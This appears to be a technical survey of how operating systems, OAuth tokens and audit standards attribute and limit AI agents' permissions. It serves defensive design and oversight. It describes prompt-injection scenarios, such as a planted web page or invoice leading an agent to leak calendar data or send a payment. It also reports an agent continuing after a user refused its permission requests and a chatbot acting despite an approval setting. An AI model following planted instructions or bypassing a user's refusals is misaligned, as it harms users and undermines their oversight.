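| IPC Inspection | A "blame map" of which requester caused the loss of which permission | No entry if the requester already had all the recipient's permissions |
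| Quire | A list of callers, which can also reach a remote server | Applications can drop earlier callers or add false ones; signed statements are stronger |
| Bugiel and colleagues' monitor | Sender tags on messages and a graph of connections | Stored decisions identify two applications but not which one asked |
| AttributionSource | The sequence of applications that receive the data | The intermediary may leave out its caller, and nobody verifies a chain of two |

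Even an accurate entry shows only that a message preceded an action. IPC Inspection treats an application as working for a sender as soon as the application receives the sender's message, whether or not that message influenced what the application did next. This is a sensible precaution for access control, but an investigator would need more evidence to conclude that the sender caused the action.

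### Later findings on Android

The problem persisted after these designs appeared. *Semi-Automated Evaluation of Access Control Enforcement in the Android Platform* (Gorski, 2020) looked for re-delegation among Android's own system services. These services often call one another, and the original caller's identity is usually lost at the second call. An application might pass a weak check at one service, and that service would then call a better-protected one under the service's own identity.

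Gorski's tool, ARF, compared the permission checks along such paths in Android 8.1.0 and narrowed 15,483 candidate paths to 490. Gorski reviewed these by hand and found 170 vulnerable paths involving 86 vulnerable APIs, the functions that applications can call. For 14 of the 86, the problem was a missing check unrelated to re-delegation. One of the others let any application add itself to a list of those allowed to use the network and keep the phone awake. Gorski identified the vulnerabilities by reading code, without building working attacks, and reported them to Google. A related tool found 12 more vulnerable APIs in Android 9, which involved protected files.

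A missing permission check is a reason to investigate a path, but it doesn't prove the path is unsafe. Gorski judged 320 paths safe. In 237 of them, one service reached another without the second service's permission check, but an outside application couldn't get at the protected data or function. In five more, the first service returned only a harmless part of the data. A strict intersection rule could have blocked these requests too.

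Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, found a similar weakness in Android 16. Developers can define custom permissions to protect their applications' components. Unless the developer chooses a stricter level, Android automatically grants a custom permission to any application that requests it. Among 19.3 million application files, Akanji and colleagues found 307 cases in which this exposed data to another developer's application without prompting the user, including contacts, text messages, location and medical records.

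They tested cases on an Android 16 device wherever the code revealed the names of the exposed data fields. In a typical test, they gave one application permission to read contacts, and it copied them into its own database. A second application, without contacts permission, then read the copy. They counted a case as confirmed only if Android's access log showed the first application reading the contacts. An investigator who relied on that log entry alone would not learn that the second application had obtained them. IPC Inspection wouldn't have prevented this, because the first application already had the data when the second one requested it.

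Akanji and colleagues also traced the requests to the code that made them. Most came from third-party libraries inside the requesting applications, so even a log that recorded the requesting application would often not show whose code had made the request.

### Agents as deputies

These designs fit well when an agent sends a message to the calendar application, because the operating system can identify both programs. But when someone plants instructions in a web page or email, the agent itself is the deputy, and the request is part of the text it reads.

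Researchers use "confused deputy" for two different situations. Siu and colleagues apply it to a user who asks an agent for something the user isn't allowed to see, such as every employee's salary. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it to an authorized agent that follows instructions planted in its input. Limiting the agent to permissions that both it and the requester hold works well for the salary request, because the employer can look up the user's permissions. The same rule would change little on the developer's Mac, because the agent has no more access than the developer. With planted instructions, the requester is whoever wrote them, and that person usually has no account to look up.

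In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025) of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. David C expects that developers can reduce the risk of planted instructions but may never eliminate it, and recommends a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

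This is close to IPC Inspection, but an agent has no equivalent of Binder to identify the sender. The agent's software can record the address of a web page, but the page may contain comments, advertisements and quotations from other people. An email can show a false sender address.

The software can also lose or change the label on a piece of text. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) reports that when a coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code gives a task to a sub-agent, the software presents the task as a message from the user. If the task includes instructions planted in a project file, they appear to have the user's authority. Android's system services lose the original caller in a similar way, but here the software also wrongly identifies the user as the source.

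IPC Inspection also ignores replies. When an agent fetches a web page, the page comes back as a reply, so without changes IPC Inspection would leave the agent's permissions intact. Indirect prompt injection ordinarily arrives in such replies, a kind of attack that Felt and colleagues set aside as uncommon.

Android can start a separate copy of an application for each untrusted message, while an agent usually keeps the user's request and a web page it reads in the same context. A developer could have a sub-agent with no permissions read the page and return a summary, but the summary could still carry instructions planted in the page to the main agent.

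### What an intersection would cost an agent

Suppose the developer's agent can read project files, read the calendar, run commands, fetch web pages and use the saved access token. A stranger who writes a web page has none of these permissions on the developer's Mac. If reading the page triggered an intersection, the agent would be left with nothing:

{project files, calendar, commands, web pages, token} ∩ ∅ = ∅

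The agent could still write an answer in the terminal, but couldn't save it or open a second page. If it looked up a single fact online before writing the status report, it could no longer read the calendar or upload the result.

Reading the calendar first would only partly help. The calendar entries would already be in the agent's context when it opened the page, so instructions planted in the page could cause the agent to send them somewhere. Preventing that would require removing the agent's ability to send data, including through web requests, since a web address can carry data. Research that alternates between private files and public pages would be almost impossible under this rule.

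A less strict version could ask the user to restore a permission, as Felt and colleagues suggested for Android. For example, the user could decide whether the agent may read the calendar after opening a particular website. The prompt would also leave a record of the website and the user's answer. But an agent may read dozens of pages for one task, and a user who sees that many prompts may start approving them without reading them.

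David C advises designing the system so that a model that reads email from strangers doesn't have access to privileged tools. The developer could follow this by using one agent for web research and another for the calendar report. The separation would be weaker if the second agent could read the first one's notes, since those could contain planted text.

### Inheritance without a request

These message checks don't apply when an agent inherits permission from its host application. The Python script in the calendar example opens the files itself, so there is no message between the script and Terminal to inspect, and the script has no permissions of its own to intersect with Terminal's.

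Dietz and colleagues faced the same difficulty with advertising on Android. Advertising code typically ran as a library inside the application that displayed the ads, and Android didn't distinguish between the two. The application could fake clicks on the ads, and it needed internet permission even if only the advertising code used it. Dietz and colleagues moved the advertising code into a separate application with its own identity and permissions, so that Quire could track the messages between the two. On a Mac, a terminal could create a similar separation by disclaiming responsibility for the agent, as LLDB does for the programs it starts.

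## Deciding whether existing consent covers the agent

A test on the developer's Mac can show that the agent is able to read the calendar, but not that the developer agreed to it. The developer gave Terminal Full Disk Access months ago for a backup script and started an agent in Terminal today, but neither decision was about letting an agent read the calendar.

### Arguments over the scope of consent

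One argument for treating the old permission as consent is that the developer installed the agent, started it in Terminal and asked it for a status report. Another is that terminals exist to run other programs. Someone who types `python` or `git` expects the command to reach the same files as the terminal, and few people would want to approve each command separately. On this view, an agent is one more command-line tool, and a user who objects to its access can start it elsewhere or turn the permission off.

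The case against is that the permission predates the agent, and the privacy settings listed Terminal without mentioning any agent. The developer also couldn't have foreseen what the agent would do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that users typically specify a goal and the agent then picks the operations as it gathers information. Different paths to the same goal can use different resources, so permission for one path need not cover another. For example, the agent could have written the status report from the project's change history, the developer's email or the calendar.

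Developers often run programs whose behavior they can't foresee, such as installers whose code they have never read. But someone could read an installer's code before running it, whereas an agent's commands don't exist until the model writes them, and a web page the agent opens along the way can change them. An agent is therefore less comparable to an ordinary child program the more material it reads from strangers.

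The objection about timing would be weaker if the developer had checked Terminal's permissions after installing the agent and left Full Disk Access on, because the old permission would then look like a current decision. Without such a check, it is hard to argue that the developer agreed to anything about the agent.

Zhou and Zhang also distinguish grants from approvals, both of which people tend to call consent. A grant delegates part of the user's authority for a task, under stated conditions. An approval explicitly confirms a sensitive operation. The request for a status report is a grant, and it plausibly covers reading a calendar, since a calendar records what happened during the week. It covers the upload less clearly, because permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to send it to someone. Terminal's Full Disk Access made the read possible, but it is little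 evidence that the grant covered either the read or the upload.

The two positions call for different permission dialogs. If consent extends to the agent, the host's dialog is enough, but it has to describe everything the user is agreeing to, for example by stating that the access also covers AI agents started in Terminal. If consent does not extend, the system needs a new dialog when the agent first requests calendar access, naming the agent, the host and the resource. Ideally the dialog would also give the reason for the request, but only the agent's software could supply it, and an agent following planted instructions could supply a false one.

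As a compromise, a host application could also list its own permissions the first time a user starts an agent in it. That would address the objections about timing and naming, and leave a dated record that the user had seen the list. It wouldn't make the agent's actions easier to predict, and like any of these dialogs, it would work only if people read it.

### How developers answer permission requests

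For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether the same patterns appeared more widely. Half of the interviewees worked in Sweden, and 12 used Claude Code. The questions about permissions were answered by 107 survey respondents; the other eight hadn't noticed agents asking for permission.

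Most respondents judged requests by their risk and scope, and by whether they fit the task:

| Response | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| More likely to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant access in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More careful with requests to write, delete or gain privileges | 76.6% |
| Less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
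| Would never grant access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |

Two of these rules conflict on the calendar read. It is read-only, which almost everyone found reassuring, but it involves personal information, which more than half would never allow. Many of these people would probably have wanted to decide whether to allow it, but macOS doesn't give them that choice when the agent inherits permission.

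A prompt doesn't guarantee a considered answer either. Only 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing the same kinds of requests. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Salerno and colleagues also report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, citing an earlier figure. This could partly be because most requests are harmless, but it fits what the interviewees described.

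Salerno and colleagues argue that software learning from past answers shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. For the same reason, repeated approval is weak evidence of consent. A developer who clicked Allow fifty times this week may have made a considered decision only two or three times.

Trust affected what people did after granting permission. While 69.2% said they stepped in to redirect or stop an agent as it worked, 40.2% let it run with little monitoring. Nearly a third watched less closely once an agent had performed reliably, and 42.1% sometimes skipped its displayed reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much to read. Some interviewees also relaxed when the agent ran in a sandbox, which is reasonable if the sandbox works.

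Two interviewees described problems that a permission check would have missed or left unclear. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too. The other refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which eventually stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. On the developer's Mac, an agent that couldn't open the calendar files could likewise use the calendar application instead. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or every way of reaching the same data.

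The answers are self-reported, and volunteers with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented. People probably also overestimate their own attention. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees said they understood only partly or not at all.

Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

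### Rules that users can change

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set rules for an agent. Their material consisted of eight peer-reviewed papers, 12 preprints and one open-source project. They classified each system by how it handles three steps:

- **Specifying a rule.** Some systems give the user no say. Others offer fixed options such as "Always", "Once" and "Never", accept plain language, or let the user write structured rules or even programs.
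- **Deriving the internal policy.** A model may predict the policy from the user's request or translate it from the user's words. Ordinary code can also do the translation, or the system can use the user's rule exactly as written.
- **Enforcing it.** Another model may judge each action, ordinary code may check it, or the system may ask the user every time.

Suppose the developer writes, "You may read my calendar this week, but don't send it anywhere." A model could translate this into a policy that allows calendar access but omits the ban on sending. Code that enforced this policy perfectly would still let the agent send the calendar elsewhere. An investigator would need both the developer's sentence and the derived policy to find the mistake.

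Michael and Roesner found three common aims in the research: little work for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that produces the same result every time. None of the 21 systems fully achieved all three.

Only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Two other systems updated their policies from the user's choices and gave the user no way to prevent or undo the updates. This undermines any claim of continuing consent, because an old permission can count as the user's present wish only if the user could have withdrawn it. The developer's Mac does better here than most of the research systems, because the user can switch off Full Disk Access.

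Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026 and found that they generally allowed such changes, with some exceptions. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, offered no way to revoke access to a folder within a session. New sessions started without access, but reopening an old one restored it. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". The browser's console showed that the software had marked the request as not requiring approval. An investigator who found "Needs approval" switched on might wrongly conclude that the user had approved the draft.

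### Windows agent accounts and workspaces

Windows can avoid some of these difficulties by giving the agent its own account. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a separate standard account, without administrator rights, for agents acting on a user's behalf. The user shares files with the agent as they would with a relative who has an account on the same PC. The first agent to use such an account was Copilot Actions, which operates applications by clicking, typing and scrolling.

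The agent works in an agent workspace, which in the initial preview was a separate Windows session with its own desktop. This let the agent use applications while the user did something else. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the feature is off by default and only an administrator can turn it on. The setting applies to everyone who uses the PC, so on a shared computer one person makes that choice for the others.

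An agent in the workspace can request access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. At first, once the feature was on, Windows granted read and write access whenever an agent needed these folders. From preview build 26100.7344, Windows asks the user by default. Each agent also has a settings page with the choices "Allow Always", "Ask every time" and "Never allow", but each choice applies to all six folders. A user therefore can't use this page to let an agent read a report in Documents while keeping it out of Pictures.

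The agent's account doesn't need to request access to folders that are open to all signed-in accounts, such as a public profile. By default, it can also use applications installed for everyone without a request.

The separate account clearly improves attribution. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) states that Windows attributes every action in the workspace to an agent identity separate from the user's. Administrators can look for that account with their usual event-log tools. In an ordinary Windows terminal, an agent's file access would appear under the user's account.

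The workspace was in private preview in November 2025, and Microsoft still described it as experimental that December. In 2026, Microsoft put the same idea into a broader product, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer declares what an agent may use, and Windows then enforces those limits. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) describes two main forms of isolation. Process isolation restricts a program within the user's own environment. Session isolation gives the agent a separate session and account, and Windows attributes the agent's activity to that account.

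MXC became generally available in October 2026, according to Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, but not every part was necessarily finished. In June, the project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, listed session isolation as experimental. The October announcement said that Microsoft Entra, the company's identity service, would "soon" help distinguish agent activity from user activity. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that policies for managing MXC through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, were also still to come. In late 2026, the tools for limiting agents were therefore more developed than the tools for identifying them.

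### What an agent account leaves open

Suppose a Windows log shows that an agent's account opened a file in Documents at 10:14. If each agent has its own account, the entry establishes which agent's account opened the file. It doesn't establish whether the agent was following the user's request, an instruction planted in a web page or a mistaken plan of its own, because the log doesn't record the text that led the model to act.

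A separate agent account is useful for distinguishing actions in the agent's session from actions in the user's session, but it doesn't show whether the user wanted the task. Microsoft blurs this difference when it says that separate identities make it easy to tell what agents do from what users initiate, because users initiate most of what agents do, including the developer's status report.

The user can also take over from an agent in the workspace. If Windows attributes every action there to the agent, that would include the user's clicks after taking over. To reconstruct the session, an investigator would need the agent's transcript and a record of when the user took control.

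### Coding agents in the user's own terminal

Starting a coding agent in a Windows terminal doesn't put it in an agent workspace. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says such an agent "runs in the user's session". The agent's tool calls and generated code can run inside containers, and Windows can tag its processes and tokens for attribution, but the agent or the organization has to adopt these options.

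Microsoft reports that GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, has adopted process isolation to restrict what the code it generates and runs can reach. But the isolated code still runs within the user's environment, so in a log that records only accounts, its actions would normally still appear under the user's account. A coding agent without any such isolation inherits the user's access.

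Moving a coding agent to its own account has drawbacks. By default, the agent can't open the keys, settings and tools that developers keep in their own profiles. Similarly, according to Microsoft, a contained tool server runs in a separate session under an agent account and has no direct access to the user's files without the user's permission. The server also has to be an `.exe` program in a registered package, so a developer can't use a Python script as is.

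### Comparing four choices

An agent can inherit the host's permissions, ask for permission under its own name, use a separate account, or run in a container or virtual machine. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so it usually separates the agent from the user's files more strongly than a container does.

| Choice | What the user sees | What the agent can reach | What the log names | What breaks |
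|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherit | No new dialog | Whatever the host and the user's account can reach | The host in macOS privacy records; the user's account in account-based logs | Little at first; reducing the host's access later also affects other tools |
| Ask again | A dialog in the agent's name for each protected resource | The user's ordinary files, plus the protected resources the user allows | The agent in privacy records; still the user's account elsewhere | Unattended tasks, and agents that the system can't identify reliably |
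| Separate account | Initial setup, then requests to share files | Shared folders and anything open to all accounts | The agent's account | Tools, keys and settings in the user's profile |
| Container or virtual machine | Initial setup, then often nothing | The files and network destinations that the policy allows | Often the user's account for process isolation; the agent's identity if it has one | Anything the policy omits |

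Containers vary the most. In the October announcement's example, a coding agent has to update a website. Its policy lets it change the website's files but only read the production server's configuration, even if the model selects changing the configuration as the fastest solution. The agent can't extend its own access because it doesn't control the policy.

How well a container enforces its policy depends on the product and version. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* quotes a warning from MXC's preview documentation that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". On Linux and macOS, MXC's network limits relied on programs cooperating, so malicious code could have ignored them. Anyone relying on MXC should check whether the warning, which predates general availability, still applies to their version.

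Microsoft also offers Cloud PCs, virtual machines in its data centers. Microsoft says the agent acts under its own identity there, and the machine resets when the task ends. A reset removes anything harmful the agent left behind. It could also destroy evidence, so an organization would have to save the logs elsewhere first.

### The calendar report under each choice

If the agent **inherits** Terminal's access, the report works as before and no dialog appears. This is reasonable when the developer has reviewed Terminal's permissions since installing the agent, the agent reads only trusted material, and a mistake would do little harm. The developer in the example never reviewed them. Turning off Full Disk Access and giving the backup script its own narrower permission would be a sensible start.

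The agent would ask again only if Terminal disclaimed responsibility for it and the agent's program had a usage description for the calendar. The developer could then allow or deny the agent by name. This works well when the developer is at the keyboard and the agent needs only a few protected resources. It would not control the upload, which uses a saved token.

With a **separate account** on the Mac, Terminal's Full Disk Access would still apply, but ordinary file permissions should keep the agent out of the developer's calendar files. The developer could export the week's events to a shared folder, and the agent would see only those events from the calendar. On Windows, the developer could put the export in Documents, but the agent could then also read and change everything else there. A separate account makes the most sense for a report that runs every week, or on a machine with several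 agents, where someone may later need to know which agent did what.

A **container or virtual machine** could hold the project files and a read-only copy of the week's events. It would allow connections only to the web service and to the company that runs the model, which the agent needs to work. Instructions planted in a project file could still mislead the agent, but couldn't make it send the events to an arbitrary website. This is the best choice when the agent reads material from strangers or runs unattended, provided the container enforces its network limits. It is a poor fit for open-ended web research, because the developer would have to allow so many destinations that the limits would offer little protection.

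The developer can combine these choices, for example by running a container under the agent's own account to get a narrow policy and a clearer log. But if they copy their saved access token into that container, the web service will still record the upload as the developer's.

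## Showing online services that an agent is acting for a user

The web service receives only the developer's saved token, so it can't tell that an agent uploaded the status report. A different token could identify both the developer and the agent. Most work on this builds on OAuth, the standard that lets people connect an application to an online account without giving it their password. OAuth is maintained by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards as documents called RFCs. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the IETF's OAuth group met several times in September 2026 to examine whether long-standing assumptions still hold, partly because software agents now act with less direct human involvement.

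### Impersonation and delegation

RFC 8693, the 2020 standard for exchanging one OAuth token for another, distinguishes two ways for a program to act for a user. Under impersonation, the program has the user's rights in some setting, and the service can't tell it apart from the user. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the service can see that it is acting for the user.

The developer's agent impersonates the developer when it uses the saved token. Some OAuth tokens also identify the application that obtained them, but if the agent had found another application's token in a settings file, the token would identify that application rather than the agent.

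Besides improving the service's log, delegation lets the service set different permissions for the developer and the agent. The service could let the developer delete reports but limit the agent to uploading them, or it could block the agent without locking the developer out.

### A token exchange

To get a delegated token, a program sends a request to an authorization server, which issues tokens for the web service. The main fields look like this:

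```
grant_type         = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token      = (the developer's token)
subject_token_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token        = (the agent's own token)
actor_token_type   = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
audience           = reports.example
scope              = reports.write
```

The subject token represents the developer, and the actor token represents the agent. The request is for a token that works only at the web service and only for uploading reports. In the standard's example of impersonation, the request has no actor token, so the new token identifies only the user.

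The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this developer. The developer's token can include a field called `may_act`, which identifies a party allowed to do so. If the server agrees, it returns a signed token with contents such as these:

```json
{
  "iss": "auth.example",
  "aud": "reports.example",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "scope": "reports.write",
  "sub": "developer-17",
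  "act": { "sub": "status-agent" }
}
```

Each field is called a claim. The top-level `sub`, for subject, identifies the developer, and `act`, for actor, identifies the agent. The other claims identify the issuer and the intended service, set an expiry time and limit what the token allows. The web service can now log that `status-agent` uploaded a report for `developer-17`.

The signature proves that the authorization server issued these claims and that nobody has changed them, but not which process on the Mac requested the token. The server can verify only that the requester presented the agent's credential. If that credential were stored in an ordinary file, another program running under the developer's account could normally read it.

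The exchange also doesn't cancel the developer's original token. If the agent still has that token, it can skip the exchange and upload the report as the developer. It is safer for a separate program to hold the original token, make the exchange and give the agent only the new token.

The name in `act` can be ambiguous too. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a November 2026 IETF discussion about the difference between identifying software and identifying one running instance of it. If `status-agent` names the product, two sessions the developer has open at once will look the same in the service's log unless each session has its own identifier.

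### Adding a sub-agent

Suppose the agent gives the upload to a sub-agent called `upload-helper`. A second exchange uses the first delegated token as the subject token and the sub-agent's credential as the actor token. The identity claims in the new token would be:

```json
{
  "sub": "developer-17",
  "act": {
    "sub": "upload-helper",
    "act": { "sub": "status-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and the inner one identifies the previous actor. Each further hop adds a level.

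RFC 8693 requires the service to base its access decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor; earlier actors are listed only for information. Even if the web service had banned `status-agent`, it could not use the inner claim to refuse this upload. Quire, the Android design, instead checked every application in the call chain.

Under the OAuth rule, a service doesn't need a policy for every agent that might appear in a chain. However, any limit on an earlier agent has to carry over into the new token's scope or expiry time, because the service won't apply it later. Investigators can still use the inner claims to see which hops the authorization server accepted. A sub-agent that reuses its parent's token without an exchange won't appear in that record.

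### Who can check that authority narrowed

The permissions in a token's `scope` should shrink, or at least not grow, as the token passes along the chain. For example:

{read, write, delete} ⊇ {read, write} ⊇ {write}

The developer can read, write and delete reports, the agent can read and write them, and the sub-agent can only write them. Narrowing permissions at each step like this is called attenuation. It limits the damage if someone takes control of the sub-agent, because they could upload a false report but not delete the real ones. Unlike the intersection rule for Android messages, attenuation does not reduce the agent's permissions when the agent reads a stranger's web page.

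The web service receives only the final scope, {write}. It can't tell from the token whether the agent ever had that permission, because the nested `act` claims contain identities but not scopes. It has to rely on the authorization server to have compared the scopes. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, notes that often only the issuer's policy prevents a later hop from exceeding the permissions of an earlier one, and the receiving service can't verify this. This is a bigger problem when the agent and the service belong to organizations with no prior agreement.

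Some tokens make the narrowing checkable. A macaroon, for instance, includes a list of restrictions and a code calculated with HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message in a way that nobody can practically reverse. Starting from the issuer's key *k*, the calculation is:

- *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, token ID)
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "reports only")
- *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "write only")

The agent passes on the token ID, the restrictions and *s*₂. The sub-agent can use *s*₂ to add another restriction, but it can't recover *s*₁ to remove "write only". A service that knows *k* can repeat the calculation and check the result. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check the token without knowing a secret. Either format can show that authority only narrowed, but a list of restrictions doesn't necessarily identify the agents that added them.

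### A valid payment from a read-only task

Suppose an accountant asks an agent to list the company's unpaid invoices. The task requires only the `invoices.read` scope, but the company gave the agent one token for all its finance tools, which also includes `payments.create`. One supplier's invoice contains a planted instruction to settle the account immediately, and the agent sends a payment request.

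The payment service finds a valid signature, the right audience and an expiry time that hasn't passed. The token correctly identifies the accountant and the agent, and its scope includes payments. The service therefore makes the payment.

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call using seven elements, which show what the service was missing:

| Element | In this case | What the service can see |
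|---|---|---|
| Chain of principals | The accountant, the company and the agent | The accountant and the agent |
| Operation | Create a payment | The same |
| Target | The payment service | The same |
| Arguments | The supplier's bank account and the amount | The same |
| Delegated scope | Reading invoices | Reading invoices and creating payments |
| Context | A request for a list of unpaid invoices | Nothing about the task |
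| Provenance | Text in a supplier's invoice | Nothing about the source |

Exchanging the broad token for one with only `invoices.read` would have stopped this payment. It wouldn't have helped if the accountant had asked the agent to pay the week's invoices, because the agent would have needed permission to pay. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can restrict a token to a particular payee and amount, but someone has to determine both correctly without relying on the planted text.

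Surapani and colleagues propose checking, at every tool call, whether the chain of delegation provides enough authority and whether the content that prompted the call should be allowed to trigger it. The payment passes the first check because the token is too broad, but fails the second because a supplier can't authorize payments from the company's account. The second check is much harder to build, because no token contains reliable evidence of which text led the model to act.

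Checking calls one at a time can also miss their combined effect. An agent could stay below a payment limit on each call and still spend too much over a day. Surapani and colleagues, whose review draws on 89 primary sources, list limits on aggregation among the main unsolved problems.

### Why tool servers should not forward tokens

Agents often reach online services through tool servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. If the developer's agent uploads its report through such a server, MCP forbids the server from forwarding the token it receives from the agent's software, although that would be the simplest design. The server may accept only tokens intended for it, and it needs a separate token to call another service.

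If a tool server forwarded the token it received to a web service, the service's log wouldn't show the server's involvement, since the token would identify only the developer and perhaps the agent. A dishonest server could also use the token anywhere else that accepted it. MCP therefore requires the client to specify the intended server when it requests a token. *Delegation Without Trust* says this requirement partly protects against stolen tokens, because a token for one server won't work at another.

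A separate token doesn't automatically show which user and agent are behind a request. If the tool server uses its own account for all its users, the web service can identify only the tool server. Much like Hardy's compiler, the server would also be using its own broad authority for whoever sends a request. It could instead use token exchange to obtain a token whose claims identify both the user and the agent.

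### A test of current frameworks

*Delegation Without Trust* examines how existing systems would cope if an attacker had complete control of an agent's model. It comes from VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents. The paper considers four attacks: misusing an agent's authority through planted text, reusing a stolen token, gaining extra permissions and exploiting a sub-agent with too much access.

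The researchers first built a system in which every sub-agent and tool shared a single broad token, and the model itself decided what to allow. All four attacks succeeded, which is unsurprising, since nothing outside the model checked the requests.

The comparison of real frameworks is more informative, though the methods varied. The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and analyzed MCP's specification. The first three had no built-in authorization and were vulnerable to all four attacks by default. None is presented as an authorization system, so developers have to add their own. MCP offered partial protection against stolen tokens but was vulnerable to the other attacks.

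The paper then compares nine standards with eight security requirements:

| Requirement | Standards that directly provide it |
|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Authority that can only narrow | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Tokens that work only for their intended holder | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Short-lived credentials | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
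| Automatic replacement of keys | SPIFFE |
| Prompt revocation throughout the chain | None |
| A complete, tamper-evident audit trail | None |
| Access decisions made outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, while mutual TLS and DPoP tie a token to a key. Based on their reading of the specifications, the researchers rate several standards as partly meeting the requirements for revocation and auditing. The ratings aren't entirely consistent. For example, MCP's support for revocation is listed as partial in one table and absent in another.

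The researchers built a broker to show that the standards' methods can work together. The broker is a program that runs outside the model and checks every tool call. It gives each sub-agent a short-lived token that is narrower than its parent's and works only with that sub-agent's identity. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 of 8,100 actions, compared with all of them when agents shared a broad token. The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its design and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds.

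The average of 1.5 reflects the size of the tasks in the simulation. An agent that manages someone's email would need far more access, and an attacker could misuse all of it. The paper reports that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks, but a scope check can block only attacks that need access beyond the agent's task. It wouldn't stop a planted instruction to upload a false status report, because the agent's token permits uploading reports. An attacker who could present the sub-agent's identity could also use its token.

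### Proposals from OpenID and NIST

The OpenID Foundation maintains sign-in standards built on OAuth. Its October 2025 paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, recommends that agents stop impersonating users and instead act by delegation, using tokens that identify both the user and the agent. According to the paper, existing standards are adequate for simple cases within one organization but have gaps when agents work across organizations or create other agents.

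In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project to demonstrate how organizations could apply existing identity standards to agents. Its concept paper covers identifying agents, authorizing them and keeping records that link their actions to people. NIST asked for public comments on the paper, which sets no requirements.

### The IETF's AUDIT proposal

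A delegated token covers one request. To reconstruct a whole task, an investigator also needs the user's instructions, the agent's decisions and the records of each service it used. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request to the IETF for a session on forming a working group to standardize these records. The IETF declined the request on July 6, and the document's public history gives no reason.

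Work on the design continued. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which contacted an airline's agent, and the user can't tell which one made the mistake. The September draft proposes four kinds of linked records, which would apply to the status report as follows:

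| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The developer asks for a status report |
| Authorization transition | The developer approves an upload |
| Delegation | The agent lets `upload-helper` write reports for 30 minutes |
| Action | `upload-helper` sends the report to the web service |

The user's software, the agent and the service each keep their own records, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. The records share a trace identifier, and each refers to an earlier event. Two optional measures provide stronger evidence. Attestation can show what software was running when a record was created, and a public or shared log that nobody can rewrite can show that the record existed at a certain time.

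In the draft, an action record links to the interaction that motivated it, but these measures can't ensure that the link is correct. If a planted web page caused the upload, the agent's software could still link the upload to the developer's request, and all the signatures would be valid. Kühlewind and Birkholz also acknowledge that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to keep records or with collusion among everyone involved.

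The draft is inconsistent about which token field identifies the user. It describes a human user as the `sub` of any token for a task, as in the RFC 8693 example above, but its own example token has the agent as `sub` and lists the user in a separate field. The draft calls its field names placeholders, but services would need to agree on the field before comparing their logs.

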